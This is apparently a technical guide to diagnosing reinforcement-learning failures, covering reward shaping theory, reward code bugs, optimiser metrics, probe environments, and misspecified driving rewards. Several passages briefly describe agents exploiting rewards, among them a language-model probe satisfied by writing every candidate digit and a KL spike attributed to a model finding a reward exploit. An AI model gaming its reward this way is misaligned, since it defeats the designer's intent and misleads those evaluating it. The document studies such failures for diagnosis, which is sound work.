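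$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In terms of action values, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, and the best action remains the best.

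Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of shaping reward that depends on transitions between states may change the best policy. Bahrpeyma stresses that some of these other kinds are still safe if the shaping reward itself meets additional conditions.

Potential-based shaping needs an extra condition when episodes end, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with one decision. One action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The starting state has potential 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, shaping raises the first return to 990 and the second to 109.9, so the agent chooses the goal with no reward. Setting the potential of both goals to zero restores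 the correct choice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same condition to the last state of an episode cut short by a time limit.

The condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change what an agent should do. Adding 1 point per step is the same as giving every state a potential of −100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, since $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$. But a final state must have zero potential, so the designer would also have to give the agent 100 points on the step that ends the episode. Without those points, the constant encourages the agent to stay alive.

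*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the only requirement for finite episodes is that every terminal state has zero potential, and that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma adds that, if the potential changes, the program must use the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and the new state's potential as it was when the agent reached it. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the guarantee may no longer apply to the original task.

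### Why safe shaping may still fail to help

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not ensure that an agent will find it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of zero terminal potential. If the only task reward is at the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same total return after shaping. For example, an agent that falls near the end of the track loses all its accumulated potential on the last step. An algorithm that learns only from complete returns therefore gains almost nothing from shaping until it succeeds. Algorithms that update from one step at a time can benefit because they use each shaping reward before the later loss cancels it. The paper's method gives up zero terminal potential, and therefore the theorem's guarantee, to speed up learning.

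Müller and Kudenko found that initial value estimates can also keep an agent from learning. They trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid and used the optimal value function as the potential, which should be the best guidance available. Agents whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, while agents that started from zero converged quickly. In this set-up, every correct move has a shaped reward of zero and every wrong move has a negative one. An agent that starts with high estimates has to try every action before it can tell them apart, and one that starts with low estimates may stick with the first poor action it tries.

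Müller and Kudenko also showed that small steps forward can earn a negative shaping reward. If the potential rises by $\delta$ from a positive value $\Phi(s)$, the shaping reward is negative whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

Suppose the walker's potential is the number of progress points it has collected, and it gains 0.19 per step. Once its potential exceeds about 19, every normal step forward earns a negative shaping reward. At 50 points, a step earns −0.31 and standing still earns −0.50. Walking remains the better choice, but an agent that learns about one action at a time and starts with value estimates of zero will lower its estimate for walking first and may try other actions instead.

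### Rewards that the observations do not predict

A correct reward can still look random to the agent if it depends on something the agent cannot observe. In Lunar Lander, for example, the agent cannot observe the wait between touchdown and the landing reward. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps, the reward is 100 points, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The correct value is 37 just after touchdown and 100 just before the reward arrives. The observations in between are identical, so the value function gives them all the same estimate. The correct values average 63.

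Just after touchdown, this estimate is 26 points too high, so whatever the agent does there looks worse than expected. Just before the reward arrives, the estimate is 37 points too low, so whatever the motors are doing then gets credit for the reward. These errors cancel out over many landings, but in a single batch they may be much larger than the real differences between actions.

PyTorch suggests checking whether a separate model can predict rewards accurately from the agent's observations and actions. If it cannot, an observation may be missing, or the environment may be inherently unpredictable. The agent's behaviour looks random or drifts without improving, and the value loss stays high in states that look the same.

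### Errors in the reward code

The effect of a reversed sign depends on the term. If the walker's forward progress has the wrong sign, the robot learns to go backwards, steadily and perhaps skilfully. If the effort penalty has the wrong sign, the robot gains points by driving its motors. Suppose the robot should lose 0.25 points per step at full power but gains them instead. Thrashing forever then gives a discounted return of 25 points, compared with 19 for steady progress, so a robot that cannot do both should thrash. This robot would look much like the failed walkers of Bjorck and colleagues, whose motor commands also stayed near their limits, although the reward in that study was sound.

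Wrong units change a term's scale. If the designer intended the penalty to be the square of the tilt in radians, a tilt of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) should carry a penalty of 0.01 points per step. With the angle in degrees, the penalty is 33 points. Four steps at that tilt then lose more points than the walker's 100-point penalty for a fall, so an agent that cannot yet stand straight loses fewer points by falling at once.

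A stale state is an out-of-date copy of the environment's state. Suppose the program computes the reward from the state before the action. If it gives the walker a reward for progress at every step, each reward arrives one step late, which changes the return only slightly. But if the only reward is for reaching the goal, the return is zero even in successful episodes, because the episode ends before the program registers the arrival.

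Potential-based shaping is especially vulnerable because it compares two states. If the program overwrites the old state before making the comparison, $s$ and $s'$ are the same and the shaping reward becomes $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$, which penalizes progress instead of rewarding it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent in a state with a potential of 50 loses half a point per step whether it moves or not, while one at the starting line, where the potential is zero, loses nothing.

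Bahrpeyma describes a related error in programs that store experience and reuse it later. The program may keep the old potential of the state the agent left but recompute the potential of the state it reached. If potentials have risen from 0 to 10 everywhere in the meantime, every stored step appears to earn 9.9 points, including steps that made no progress. Recomputing both potentials with the current function avoids the mismatch, although the rewards still change during training.

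### Which faults look erratic?

The table lists the likely result of each fault. The task measure in the third column is a measure of success separate from the reward, such as whether the robot reached the goal.

| Fault | Likely behaviour | Trace in the logs | Looks erratic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Continued randomness | Flat return with rare spikes; entropy stays high | Yes |
| Large term the agent cannot influence | Continued randomness | Noisy return; high value loss | Yes |
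| Large or easy term the agent can influence | Freezing, or steady pursuit of that term | One term improves and the others stay flat | Rarely |
| Step costs with a cheap way to end | Early termination | Episodes shorten as return rises | At first sight |
| Early failures of a necessary action | Freezing | Frequency of that action falls to almost zero | No |
| Bonus for approach with no charge for retreat | Looping | Shaping reward rises; task measure stays flat | Only in tight loops |
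| Reward the observations do not predict | Randomness or drift | Value loss stays high in similar-looking states | Often |
| Reversed sign on progress | Steady movement the wrong way | Logged return rises; task measure stays flat | No |
| Reversed sign on effort | Motors at full power | Effort term rises; entropy may fall | Yes |
| Wrong units | Freezing or early termination | One term is far larger than intended | Sometimes |
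| Goal reward computed from a stale state | Continued randomness | Return is zero even when the task measure shows success | Yes |

When an agent never earns a sparse reward, its behaviour depends on its learning algorithm. A policy-gradient agent keeps acting at random. A deep Q-network acts less randomly as its exploration rate (epsilon) falls, and then mostly repeats whichever actions its network happens to rate highest. It may spin on the spot or push against a wall, which looks like a settled habit even though the agent has learned nothing about the task.

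More training may help an agent that has not yet found a sparse reward or that has to average out noise, but it will not help a robot that thrashes because its effort penalty has the wrong sign. That robot has already learned that thrashing earns reward, so further training will make it thrash more consistently.

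## How are optimiser, hyperparameter and code faults ruled out?

A walking agent may thrash because its effort penalty is reversed or because its network is saturated, and the two faults need different repairs. WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, which is meant for course projects and attempts to reproduce research, advises against the common reaction of lowering the learning rate or training for longer, because each change adds a new variable and makes the original fault harder to find. An engineer should first work out which part of the training process broke.

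Checking the training log first takes little effort, but a faulty reward can produce almost any reading that a faulty optimiser can. Small experiments with known answers give stronger evidence.

### How far each update moves the policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the policy before and after an update, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\big].$$

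If a bell curve keeps its spread $\sigma$ while its mean moves by $d$, the divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. Suppose an update moves the mean command to each of the walker's four motors by 0.1. With $\sigma = 1$, the total divergence is $4 \times 0.01/2 = 0.02$. The sample PPO code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses this value as its target and makes no further passes over a batch once the divergence exceeds 0.03. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the same movement gives 0.5. The divergence can therefore jump late in training at an unchanged learning rate, simply because the policy's spread has narrowed.

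Bista attributes a jump in the divergence to a learning rate that is too high, too many passes over the same data, or advantages that are too large. A divergence near zero suggests that the updates are too small. A faulty reward can also cause either reading. If a term in the wrong units makes the advantages 1,000 times larger, a plain gradient step grows as much as it would if the learning rate were 1,000 times higher. If all returns are equal, the advantages and the divergence are both zero, and the log looks as it would with a learning rate that is far too small. The spread of the advantages distinguishes these two cases, because it is zero when all returns are equal but a tiny learning rate leaves it unchanged.

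Many PPO programs hide that evidence. They subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the reward no longer affects the policy update. If every reward is zero, the advantages contain only the value network's small errors, and the division makes these as large as real advantages would be. The policy then drifts aimlessly while its KL divergence looks normal. Normalisation also gives rare events a large weight. One success among 1,000 otherwise identical samples has a normalised advantage of about 32. An engineer should therefore log the spread of the advantages before the program normalises them.

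PPO also records a clipping rate. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ and, with the usual limit of 0.2, maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

With PPO's clipping, an action that has an advantage of 2 and has become 40% more likely contributes 2.4 to the objective instead of 2.8, and making it even more likely does not increase that contribution. The clipping rate is the share of samples whose ratio of new to old action probability lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Bista links a very high rate to stale data or an excessive policy step. Oversized rewards can also cause an excessive step, so a high clipping rate does not rule out a reward fault.

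A related measure used with language models is the KL divergence between the current model and a fixed reference version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives four possible causes of a sudden rise in it, only some of which are optimiser faults: an excessive learning rate, a model that has found an exploit in the reward, a model that has collapsed onto one kind of answer, and a value function that has diverged.

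### Gradient norms

The gradient norm is the length of the vector of proposed weight changes, before the optimiser scales it. Bista links an exploding or vanishing norm to the learning rate, the scale of the advantages or a saturated network. Many programs shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit (gradient clipping), so the engineer needs the norm from before clipping. A norm of zero could mean that the network has saturated, as in the failed walkers of Bjorck and colleagues, or that the reward gives every action the same return. To tell these apart, the engineer can check whether the motor commands are stuck at their limits, which would suggest saturation.

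A training run can have a severe gradient problem that doesn't show in its return curve. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained language-model agents with several variants of one method. The variant without a KL penalty had a gradient norm of about 47,000 at step 90. Another variant's norm was 0.019, yet every variant had a training reward above 0.93.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports the opposite difficulty, a clear warning without a clear cause. Three configurations diverged before the researchers could evaluate them: one with the original settings, one with the learning rate cut from 0.00005 to 0.00002, and one with the gradient limit cut from 1.0 to 0.2. Each time, the gradient spiked one or two batches before the KL divergence passed its limit. The run with the tighter gradient limit had reached a win rate of 0.604, with a falling loss and a smooth KL curve, before it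 failed. The researchers conclude that these observations do not identify the cause. They had learned little from changing two plausible settings, which is the risk that WalkingLabs describes.

### Value errors and explained variance

The value loss is the average squared difference between the value network's predictions and their targets. When it explodes, Bista suggests checking the scale of the targets, the learning rate and the terminal mask, which stops the program from adding future value after an episode has ended. Large rewards alone can also make the loss very high. If every reward is multiplied by 100 and the predictions stay equally accurate in relative terms, the loss becomes 10,000 times larger.

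Explained variance removes the effect of scale:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

Explained variance is 1 when the predictions $V$ track the returns $G$ perfectly, 0 when they do no better than a constant, and negative when they do worse. A huge value loss with an explained variance of 0.9 suggests large rewards and a working value network. According to Bista, a value near zero or below suggests that the network is not learning useful predictions. The reward may still be responsible, because even a sound network will score poorly if the reward depends on something the agent cannot observe, as in Lunar Lander. If no episode ever earns a reward, both variances are close to zero and the ratio is meaningless.

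Explained variance is also unaffected by constant errors, so predictions that are all 1,000 points too high can still score a perfect 1. Some programs compute it against targets that include the network's predictions, which inflates the score. It is safer to compare the predictions with complete returns from finished episodes.

To test whether the scale of the rewards is the problem, the engineer can divide every reward and the weight of any entropy bonus by 100, then train again with the same seeds. This does not change which policy is best. If the explosion disappears, the size of the rewards was part of the cause, and the engineer can look for the term that makes them so large.

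### Five tiny environments with known answers

The usual way to check learning code is to run it on a simple standard task. In a blog post that tsvikas quotes in *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, Andy Jones objects that such tasks, like loss curves, give at best a noisy indication that something is wrong. He proposes probe environments, which are so small that the correct answer is known exactly and a failure points to one part of the code.

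AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a help page for a training library, recommends Jones's post and supplies ready-made probes. The code in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* includes the correct answers:

| Probe | What happens | Correct answer | A failure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | One observation, one action, a reward of 1, and the episode ends | Value of 1 | The value network's loss |
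| Reward predictable from the observation | The observation is 0 or 1 at random, and the reward is −1 or +1 to match | Values of −1 and +1 | The value network's learning |
| Delayed reward | Observation 0 brings no reward; observation 1 follows and brings a reward of 1 | Values of 0.99 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ | Discounting |
| Reward dependent on action | One observation and two actions, worth −1 and +1 | $Q$ of −1 and +1; always choose the second action | The policy's loss or its updates |
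| Both combined | The observation is 0 or 1; an action earns +1 if it matches and −1 if it does not | $Q$ of +1 and −1 after observation 0, and −1 and +1 after observation 1 | The whole algorithm, the batching of data, or hyperparameters |

The probes for constant, predictable and delayed rewards come first because they offer only one action, so the policy cannot affect the result. If an agent passes them but fails a probe with two actions, the engineer can blame the policy code. The tests are also quick. For a deep Q-network, AgileRL allows 3,000 learning steps for the delayed reward and 1,000 for each of the others.

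A wrong estimate often shows which bug is present. If the program ignores the end of an episode, then in the constant-reward probe it will add the discounted value of a next step that does not exist. Its estimate will satisfy $V = 1 + 0.99V$ and climb towards 100 instead of 1. In the delayed-reward probe, an estimate of 1 for the first step means the program does not discount, 0.98 means it discounts twice, and 0 means the later reward never reaches the earlier step.

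Stable-Baselines3 warns of another bug that causes no error message, a mismatch in the shapes of two arrays. If a program stores 256 predictions as a column and 256 targets as a row, subtracting one from the other produces a table of 65,536 differences, and minimising their squares pulls every prediction towards the average target. The program still passes the constant-reward probe, where the average is the right answer, but it fails when the reward depends on the observation, because it predicts roughly 0 for both observations instead of −1 and +1.

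The walker needs the continuous-action versions of the probes. In AgileRL's action-dependent probe, the action $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and the reward is $-(1-a)^2$, so the best action is 1. A saturated policy that always outputs its upper limit would pass this probe without learning anything. The combined probe detects this fault because the policy has two outputs and must swap them between 0 and 1 when the observation changes.

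AgileRL's probes for language models contain a similar loophole. In one probe, the model reads a digit and earns +1 if its text contains the right answer, which is always 1, 2 or 3. A model that writes all three digits gets full reward every time without using the input. Exact-match scoring, which some of AgileRL's test scripts use, exposes this.

Passing all five probes shows that the basic updates work on episodes of one or two steps. The probes involve no physics, hardly any exploration and none of the walker's reward code. They also never reach a time limit, which a program must handle separately from a true ending, according to Stable-Baselines3. A walker making steady progress has a value of about 19, but if the program treats the time limit like a fall, the target for the last step is only 0.19. The robot cannot observe the clock, so similar states then get contradictory targets.

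### Swapping the task, the program or the reward

An engineer can test larger parts of the system by replacing one part with something that already works. Running the same learning code on a solved benchmark takes the new environment and its reward out of the test. PyTorch recommends small problems with known optimal returns, such as grid worlds, and Schulman suggested Pendulum in the 2017 lecture that williamFalcon recorded. For continuous actions, Stable-Baselines3 proposes moving from Pendulum to a simulated running robot and then to the hard version of Bipedal Walker, and comparing scores with those of its collection of tuned agents.

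If the code fails on a benchmark with settings known to work there, the new reward cannot be the cause of that failure. Passing the benchmark rules out faults only in the code that the benchmark runs. For example, a program that balances a pole by choosing between left and right never runs the code that draws motor speeds from a normal distribution. Reproducing a published experiment is a harder test of the same kind. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a first-hand account of one attempt, describes the work as a lot trickier than expected.

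The reverse swap keeps the new task and replaces the learning code with a trusted library. If the library's agent learns the task, the environment and reward are good enough for at least one learner, and the engineer should inspect the original code and its settings. If it also fails, the reward may be at fault, but the environment may instead be broken or the library's settings may not suit it. According to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, default settings do not work for every environment.

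The engineer can also keep the task and the code but replace the reward with one that any working agent should learn quickly. For the walker, this could be minus the squared difference between one knee's angle and a target angle. Even random movements change the angle immediately, so the agent gets useful information from the first episode. An agent that learns to hold the angle must be receiving usable observations, moving the right motor and updating its policy. This reward doesn't test whether the feet grip the ground, though, so the engineer should choose an easy reward that depends on whichever part of the environment they suspect.

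The results are most useful in combination:

| Own code on a benchmark | Trusted code on the new task | Own code on the new task with an easy reward | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Learns | Either result | Own code or its settings |
| Fails | Fails | Either result | Own code first, then repeat the tests |
| Learns | Learns | Either result | Settings for this task, or code that the benchmark does not use |
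| Learns | Fails | Fails | Environment: action scaling, observations, resets |
| Learns | Fails | Learns | Original reward, exploration, training time, settings, or physics that the easy reward does not involve |

Even the last row leaves several possible causes besides the reward. "Learns" should mean that the agent learns with most seeds, because one lucky or unlucky run could lead the engineer to choose the wrong row.

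### A robot arm that would not lift a cube

In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) describes a case in which the reward got most of the attention but the main faults were elsewhere. He wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. With help from the language model Claude, he adapted a working version of the task from a project called mjlab, which had used a different arm.

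At first the arm did not move, even when Frizza replaced the agent with a random policy, so the learning algorithm could not be at fault. The program was multiplying the agent's outputs by too small a number before sending them to the joints. After he fixed this, the arm jittered and moved its gripper close to the cube, but never lifted it.

He spent a lot of time on the reward, adding a term for closing the gripper near the cube, changing how sharply other terms rose as the gripper approached, and adjusting the weights. Meanwhile he found several faults in the environment. The cube was too large for the gripper, and the adapted program gave the agent no control over the gripper, so no reward could have taught it to grasp.

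Some runs also crashed with infinite or undefined numbers. Recordings of the last 100 time steps showed the arm passing through itself, and later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the base until the cube shot away. Frizza made the simulated contacts less stiff and ended episodes when the arm touched itself. When he operated the arm by hand, he still could not grip the cube properly. This test involved no agent and no reward, so the fault had to be in the physical model. Replacing the detailed gripper shape with simple boxes and using a more accurate friction model fixed the grip.

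Frizza first tried to remove the remaining jitter by changing the reward to penalise all joint speeds, instead of only those above 0.5 radians per second. This helped a little, but the penalty grew with the square of the speed, so a jitter of 0.1 radians per second was penalised only a hundredth as much as a movement at 1 radian per second. He then made the simulated motors follow commands less tightly, and the agent finally learned to lift the cube. It learned best with the default rewards, and he concluded that his changes to them had distracted him from the real problem.

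The reward was partly at fault. The adapted program penalised the gripper for approaching the ends of its range, although the task required it to open and close fully, and Frizza had to remove that penalty. He made the repairs one after another without testing each separately, so it is unclear from his account which were essential. The extra reward terms helped somewhat with diagnosis, because when the arm did not close its gripper even with a reward for doing so, he had reason to look for a deeper fault. The reference version's reward had already worked on another arm, which gave him another reason to do so.

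### Why a small hyperparameter sweep comes last

A hyperparameter sweep trains agents with different combinations of settings and compares the results. It is necessary because settings that work on a benchmark may fail on a new task. But a sweep cannot correct a fault such as a gripper that the agent does not control, and running one before the quicker tests may waste days of computing.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how sensitive PPO is to its hyperparameters. They tried five values each for the policy network's learning rate, the value network's learning rate, the weight of the entropy bonus, and a setting that controls how the program estimates returns, which gave 625 combinations. They ran every combination 200 times on each of five simulated robots, for PPO and six variants of it, for a total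 of more than 4.3 million runs.

They converted scores on each robot to a common scale, $\Gamma(e,h)$ for environment $e$ and settings $h$, and defined sensitivity as

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h).$$

The sensitivity is the average score when each environment has its own best settings, minus the average score of the best single combination of settings used in all of them. Suppose one combination scores 0.9 on a running robot and 0.2 on a swimming one, another scores 0.3 and 0.8, and a third scores 0.7 and 0.6. Separate tuning gives an average of 0.85 and the best single combination gives 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

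Adkins and colleagues found substantial sensitivity to hyperparameters even though the five robots were fairly similar. One combination of settings that did very well on the running robot did poorly on the swimming one. All three forms of advantage normalisation they tested raised the best achievable score, but also made the result depend more on tuning for each robot. An engineer who has normalised advantages to protect against badly scaled rewards therefore still needs to check the other settings. The study covered only PPO on these five tasks, so sensitivity may differ elsewhere.

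A diagnostic sweep can be much smaller. Testing three learning rates, each ten times the last, with three weights for the entropy bonus and five seeds takes 45 runs. Using several seeds matters because the best result in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose all nine combinations are equally good and, as in the earlier walker example, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 19.2. With one seed each, the top combination will beat the true average by about 29 points by chance. Averaging five seeds reduces this to about 13 points, and training the top combination again with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its score. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, another first-hand account, says that very high statistical significance is often out of reach and that any change to the code may add a new bug.

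The engineer should rank the combinations by a task measure, such as the distance the walker covers, as well as by return. If the reward is faulty, the combination with the highest return may just be the best at exploiting the fault. In an invented example from Bista, a learned controller for network traffic scores 18.7 points, compared with 14.2 for the existing one. However, its 95th-percentile message delay is 31.8 milliseconds, which exceeds the service's limit, while the existing controller's is 19.5. Bista advises against switching to another learning algorithm in response, because the reward gives too little weight to the slowest messages.

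If the agent learns the task on most seeds with several neighbouring combinations of settings, the original settings were probably at fault. If only a learning rate 1,000 times smaller works, the engineer should check the units of the reward before accepting it as a fix. If every combination in the sweep fails, a settings fault is less likely, though working settings may still lie outside the tested range. If the code has also passed its probes and the environment its own checks, the reward is much more likely to be at fault.

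## Does the written reward favour the wanted behaviour?

If an agent still behaves erratically after the learning code, its settings and the environment have passed their tests, the reward may be misspecified, or it may favour the right behaviour but the agent has not found it. The agent can behave the same way in both cases, so an engineer has to work out which behaviour the reward favours.

### Two agents in the same pit

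Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produced both faults by changing a single number. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and should reach the bottom-right corner, at least eight steps away. The grid contains two pits, each four steps from the start. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit, and both end the episode. It loses 0.1 points for every other step. The agent uses tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of $Q$ for every cell and move, and during training it picks its move at random 30% of the time.

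Jueng changed the pit reward from −10 to +5 and trained ten agents, each with a different seed, for 600 episodes. All ten learned to walk into a pit. With a pit reward of +20, all ten did the same.

On so small a grid, a computer can find the best policy exactly by value iteration. This method repeatedly sets each cell's value to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, until the values stop changing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the eight-step route to the goal is worth

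$$-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{6} 0.95^k + 10 \times 0.95^7 \approx 6.38,$$

and the four-step route to a pit with reward $R$ is worth

$$-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{2} 0.95^k + 0.95^3 R \approx 0.857R - 0.285.$$

The pit is therefore worth about 4.0 when $R$ is 5 and 16.86 when $R$ is 20. To find where the best policy changes, note that both routes cost the same for the first three steps. On the fourth step the agent either collects $R$ or keeps paying until it collects 10 on the eighth. The two are equal when

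$$R = 10 \times 0.95^4 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) \approx 7.774.$$

A pit reward of +5 is below this threshold, so the written reward still favours the goal. The agents missed the better route because of an exploration failure. The pits are closer than the goal and end the episode, so the agents had little chance to reach the goal and learn its value. A reward of +20 is above the threshold, so the agents did what the reward favours, and the fault is reward misspecification. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for a badly specified reward. A bug is unlikely to explain either result, because the same algorithm chose an optimal move in 98.5% of cells on average when trained for much longer with the original rewards.

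As with the looping bonus, the result depends on the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.854, the threshold falls below 5 and the pit becomes the best choice even at +5.

The engineer could also tell the two cases apart without computing the best policy, by starting some training episodes next to the goal. This does not change the best route from the usual starting cell. With a pit reward of +5, the agent would discover the goal's value and could learn to reach it from further away. With a pit reward of +20, a well-trained agent would still choose the pit from the usual start.

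### Scoring behaviour of known quality

Value iteration is impractical for the two-legged walker because its 24 readings can take far too many combinations of values. The engineer can instead run the reward code on behaviour of known quality, which could include a demonstration by a person, a scripted policy (a controller written by hand), and familiar failures such as standing still. Behaviour the designer prefers should earn a higher return. The comparison involves no training, so a poor optimiser cannot affect it. Researchers have also used scripted policies to exploit the rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. For a learned reward that scores camera images, an engineer can check the scores it gives to an agent's early attempts.

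If a demonstration earns a higher return than the agent, the agent has not found the best behaviour under the written reward. The engineer should then look at exploration, training time and settings. A lower return is harder to interpret, because the demonstration may be clumsy. In the grid with a pit reward of +5, a scripted route that reaches the goal in 14 steps is worth 4.16 points, more than the pit, but a 16-step route is worth only 3.56. An engineer who tested only the longer route would wrongly conclude that the reward favours the pit.

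The walker shows why the engineer should calculate the discounted return as well as the ordinary score. The figures below leave out the effort and head-movement terms and assume the walker earns 300 points for progress per 1,600 steps.

| Behaviour | Score | Discounted return from the start ($\gamma = 0.99$) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks the whole track | 300 | 19 |
| Walks for 300 steps, then falls | −44 | 13 |
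| Stands still until time runs out | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no progress and falls on step 50 | −100 | −61 |

Standing still scores higher than walking for 300 steps and falling. Walking has the higher discounted return, because the progress begins at once and the fall comes much later. At this pace, a walker has to stay up for about 533 steps before falling to outscore standing still, but only about 185 steps to beat it on discounted return. Whether the reversal matters depends on the designer. A fall does no damage in simulation, but a company with one expensive robot might prefer it to stand still.

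A reward can rank a few examples correctly and still allow an exploit that nobody thought to include. The engineer should therefore add recordings of the agent's own behaviour to the comparison as training continues.

### Return against task measure

Together, the return and the task measure (success by the designer's own standard) narrow down the cause:

| Return | Task measure | Likely explanation | What to do next |
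|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Reward and training both work under the tested conditions | Test in new conditions and watch recordings for side effects |
| High | Low | Reward misspecification or an error in the reward code | Find which reward terms the unwanted behaviour collects |
| Low | High | The reward undervalues success, or the task measure ignores a real cost | Check the success term, the size of the penalties and the task measure |
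| Low | Low | Exploration failure, a weak learning signal, poor settings, a bug or too little training; the reward may also be wrong | Score a demonstration under the same reward |

A return is "high" only relative to a reference point, such as the return of a good demonstration. The agents that chose the +5 pit had a return of about 4.0, which might look like success to someone who did not know that 6.38 was possible. Measured against the best policy, they belong in the last row, and the agents with the +20 pit belong in the second row.

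An agent that still acts at random usually belongs in the last row too, where the two measures are least informative about the reward. Scoring a competent demonstration helps in this case. If it scores well, the reward favours success over the agent's present behaviour, and the search for the fault can move to exploration and training. If it scores no better than random movement, the reward or its code needs attention before any more training. A robot that thrashes because its effort penalty has the wrong sign also looks random, but its return is high, so it belongs in the second row.

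Published results often leave out one of the two measures. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined eight papers that used reward shaping, and only three reported the return. When a car crashed often in one of the other five, readers could not tell whether the algorithm had failed to maximise the reward or the reward had encouraged bad driving.

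### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail and asked the authors for missing information. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
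|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the eight studied in detail discussed such a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Higher return for the outcome people consider worse | Seven of nine rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Return favours driving at an unacceptable crash rate | All nine rewards |
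| Loopholes | The agent learns unwanted behaviour that raises its return | No catastrophic case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something that matters | Example: no term for passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
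| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well | All eight papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, end conditions or length of a time step is missing | Nine of ten papers |

A reward for the driving simulator CARLA shows how the second check works. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. It loses 2 points if it moves entirely onto the pavement and 2 if it moves entirely into the opposite lane, with smaller losses for partial overlap. Total collision damage takes away only 0.00002 points, equal to 0.02 millimetres of progress, if the simulator measures damage from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume. Suppose the car accelerates to 60 km/h on a one-kilometre route. A safe trip earns $1{,}000 + 3 = 1{,}003$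 points. A car that swerves into the opposite lane halfway and is destroyed earns $500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002$, or about 501. A parked car earns 0. The safe trip scores highest, but the crash scores higher than staying parked.

These totals are undiscounted. At ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, progress before the crash is worth about 158 points at the start of the drive, compared with 166 for the whole drive. A crash halfway therefore reduces the discounted value of the agent's progress by only about 5%.

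The third check measures how much risk the reward tolerates. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}.$$

In another of the papers, a car had to cross an intersection. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a safe crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time ran out. Driving therefore earns more than waiting if the probability of a safe crossing is above about 0.835, which is just over five safe crossings for every crash. With a crossing about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 110 metres. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving with a collision about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

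One of the seven rewards that scored a crash higher than staying parked came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The figures also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but these assumptions hardly affect the result for CARLA, because its penalty for damage is close to zero. The designer would need a crash penalty of about a million points to make driving worthwhile only when the agent crashes less than once per 1,000 km.

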